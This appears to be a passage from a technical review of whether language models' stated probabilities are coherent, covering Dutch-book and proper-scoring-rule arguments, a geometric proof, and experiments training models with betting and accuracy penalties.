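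Hájek warns that two differing evaluations may show only *inconstancy*, as when a chef's cooking varies from day to day. A model whose answers scatter randomly around coherent averages is inconstant. He also asks whether someone who doesn't notice that two descriptions are equivalent is inconsistent or has just failed to work something out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who is not certain of Fermat's Last Theorem because they don't know that someone has proved it. Any price below 1 for a bet on the theorem exposes them to a sure loss, although their doubt reflects the evidence they have.

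Smolin and Wilder treat a stated probability as a noisy measurement of a hidden number, so incoherent quotes could come from coherent beliefs. However, each of their cases concerns only one event. A model could consistently act on 0.6 when asked about A and on 0.5 when asked about "not A", and do well on their test even though the two numbers sum to 1.1. An evaluator could check for this by using their method to infer hidden numbers for several related events, then running the linear program on those numbers.

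Yamin and colleagues did examine related probabilities, comparing a model's probability that a patient had the condition with the value implied by its answers about patient subgroups. The models' errors were mostly much larger than those of a statistical model trained on the true probabilities, and the models whose choices best matched their stated probabilities did not consistently do better on this check. A model can therefore base its choices on a stated probability that conflicts with its others. If the conflict also persists across repetitions and wordings, and distortion in the answers cannot explain it, "incoherent beliefs" is a fair description.

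Goldstein considers a stronger conclusion, that models open to exploitation may have no beliefs at all. He draws on a philosophical tradition that holds that belief requires a minimum of coherence. Researchers have looked for coherent probabilities inside models, but he replies that such internal states do not play the role of beliefs unless they combine with desires to produce sensible actions. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that models in simple grid worlds described in text often represented the situation more reliably than their actions reflected it.

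But a model with such gaps may still have beliefs. Smolin and Wilder point out that people also contradict themselves and break the probability axioms, yet their beliefs help to predict what they do. One hidden number per case predicted the strongest models' answers well, which would be hard to explain if those models had nothing like beliefs.

### An argument that needs no bets

Incoherent quotes also have a fault unrelated to trading. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) prove that for every incoherent list of probabilities, some coherent list scores better in every outcome.

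In the example, E cannot happen without F, but a forecaster gives E a probability of 0.95 and F a probability of 0.55. The penalty is the sum of the squared errors, as in the Brier score. The last column shows the nearest coherent list of probabilities.

| What happens | Penalty for 0.95 and 0.55 | Penalty for 0.60 and 0.90 | Penalty for 0.75 and 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E and F | 0.205 | 0.170 | 0.125 |
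| F only | 1.105 | 0.370 | 0.625 |
| Neither | 1.205 | 1.170 | 1.125 |

Both coherent lists beat the incoherent one in every row, so the forecaster could have known in advance that either would do better.

The proof is geometric. Treat each outcome as a point *v* with a coordinate of 1 for every event that happens and 0 for every event that does not. The coherent lists are the weighted averages of these points, so they form a convex set. Let *g* be the point in this set nearest to an incoherent list *f*. Seen from *g*, the directions to *f* and to any outcome *v* must be at least 90 degrees apart, because otherwise a small step from *g* towards *v* would lead to a coherent list closer to *f*. It follows that

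|*f* − *v*|² ≥ |*f* − *g*|² + |*g* − *v*|².

A list's total penalty is its squared distance from the actual outcome. Moving from *f* to *g* therefore lowers the penalty by at least |*f* − *g*|², whatever the outcome. In the example, this minimum reduction is 0.08, which equals the improvement in the first and last rows.

A coherent list cannot be improved in this way. Some probability distribution gives the events exactly the probabilities in the list, and under that distribution the list has a lower expected penalty than any other. If a different list did at least as well in every outcome, its expected penalty would be at least as low, which is a contradiction.

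Predd and colleagues extend both results to every continuous *proper* scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty only by stating their actual probability. For example, with squared errors, someone who thinks an event has a probability of 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 if they state 0.6 and 0.2425 if they state 0.65.

This argument replaces the premises about prices and combined bets with an assumption that forecasts should be accurate by some such rule. The evaluator must still identify the relations among the events correctly. If an evaluator wrongly treats two weather stations as one and averages the quotes, the forecasts may get worse. The argument also applies to every noisy list, so it can't be used to distinguish noise from persistent incoherence. The gain may also be tiny. A profit of 0.0021, the average against GPT-OSS-120B, guarantees a reduction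 in the total penalty of only about four millionths.

A better Brier score does not guarantee more correct answers. Dragonevskiy adjusted a small model's probabilities for 412 claims to make them coherent. Reconciling a claim with its negation raised the share of correct answers from 53 to 61 percent, but reconciling two phrasings of one claim lowered it from 50 to 47 percent.

Making a model's probabilities consistent can reduce its number of correct answers, which is compatible with the theorem. Suppose a model gives a true claim a probability of 0.52 in one phrasing and 0.30 in another. Changing both to 0.41 lowers the total squared error from 0.72 to 0.70, but it also makes the first answer wrong, because the probability is now below 0.5.

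### What a pass shows

A model can pass and still be badly wrong, like the coherent flat-earther whom Dragonevskiy mentions.

A pass also applies only to the quotes the evaluator collected. A model can be coherent at every moment and still lose to a bettor who trades before and after new evidence, a result Hájek attributes to David Lewis. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 that interest rates will fall and 0.8 that a share will rise if they do, but its policy is to lower the second number to 0.6 once rates have fallen. The bettor sells the model the conditional ticket for 0.8 now and, if rates fall, buys an ordinary ticket on the share from the model for 0.6, so the model loses 0.2 in that case. The bettor also sells the model 0.2 units of a ticket on falling rates, at 0.5 per unit. The model then loses 0.1 whether or not rates fall.

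Extreme confidence helped Dragonevskiy's largest Qwen model pass. He measured confidence by scoring each probability from 0, for an answer of 0.5, to 1, for complete certainty. A probability of about 0.05 or 0.95 scores 0.70 on this scale. The largest model's tenth-percentile score was between 0.70 and 0.94, depending on the type of check, even though some claims concerned invented objects it could know nothing about. The smallest Qwen model mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

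The low violations of the larger Qwen models are therefore weak evidence of well-organised beliefs. SmolLM3, more sensibly, was much more confident about real things than about invented ones, so training a model of this size does not inevitably produce extreme confidence.

His training experiments show how a model can become coherent without becoming informative. He trained the smallest Qwen model on facts with known answers. In some runs, he added a penalty equal to the profit a bettor could guarantee from a claim and its negation, or from one claim in two formats. A later experiment added a Brier penalty for inaccurate probabilities on claims with known answers.

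| Measure | Before training | Facts only | Facts and betting penalty | With the accuracy penalty as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit on a claim and its negation | 0.237 | 0.331 | 0.003 | 0.0015 |
| Correct answers about new facts | 55% | 86% | 79% | 85% |
| Correct answers to chains of comparisons | 72% | 95% | 70% | 91% |

Training on facts alone made the model more accurate but less coherent about negation. The betting penalty almost eliminated the incoherence, but in two of the four runs the model's accuracy on chains of comparisons fell to chance. Dragonevskiy found two forms of this collapse. In one, the model answered 0.5 to everything. In the other, it gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but were unrelated to the truth.

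A broader test, such as Andrews and Sarkar's questions about a share, would have detected the first form. If the extreme answers all fit one possible outcome, only a comparison with the facts can detect the second form, however many linked events the test includes.

With the accuracy penalty, eight of ten runs met the standard for stability that Dragonevskiy had set in advance, and one of the other two narrowly missed it. The penalty may not be the only reason, because he also began saving the best version from each run, using a score that included accuracy on facts. With the same settings, accuracy on facts still fell to 51 percent in one of four runs on the seven-billion-parameter model. This did not happen in four small follow-up runs, two with a weaker betting penalty and two with a stronger accuracy penalty.

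Dragonevskiy also trained the smallest model with the accuracy penalty but without the betting penalty. The median profit on negation fell from 0.282 with facts alone to 0.118 in the same experiment. But the mean profit between formats did not improve. It was 0.137 with the accuracy penalty, 0.116 with facts alone, and 0.041 with both penalties.
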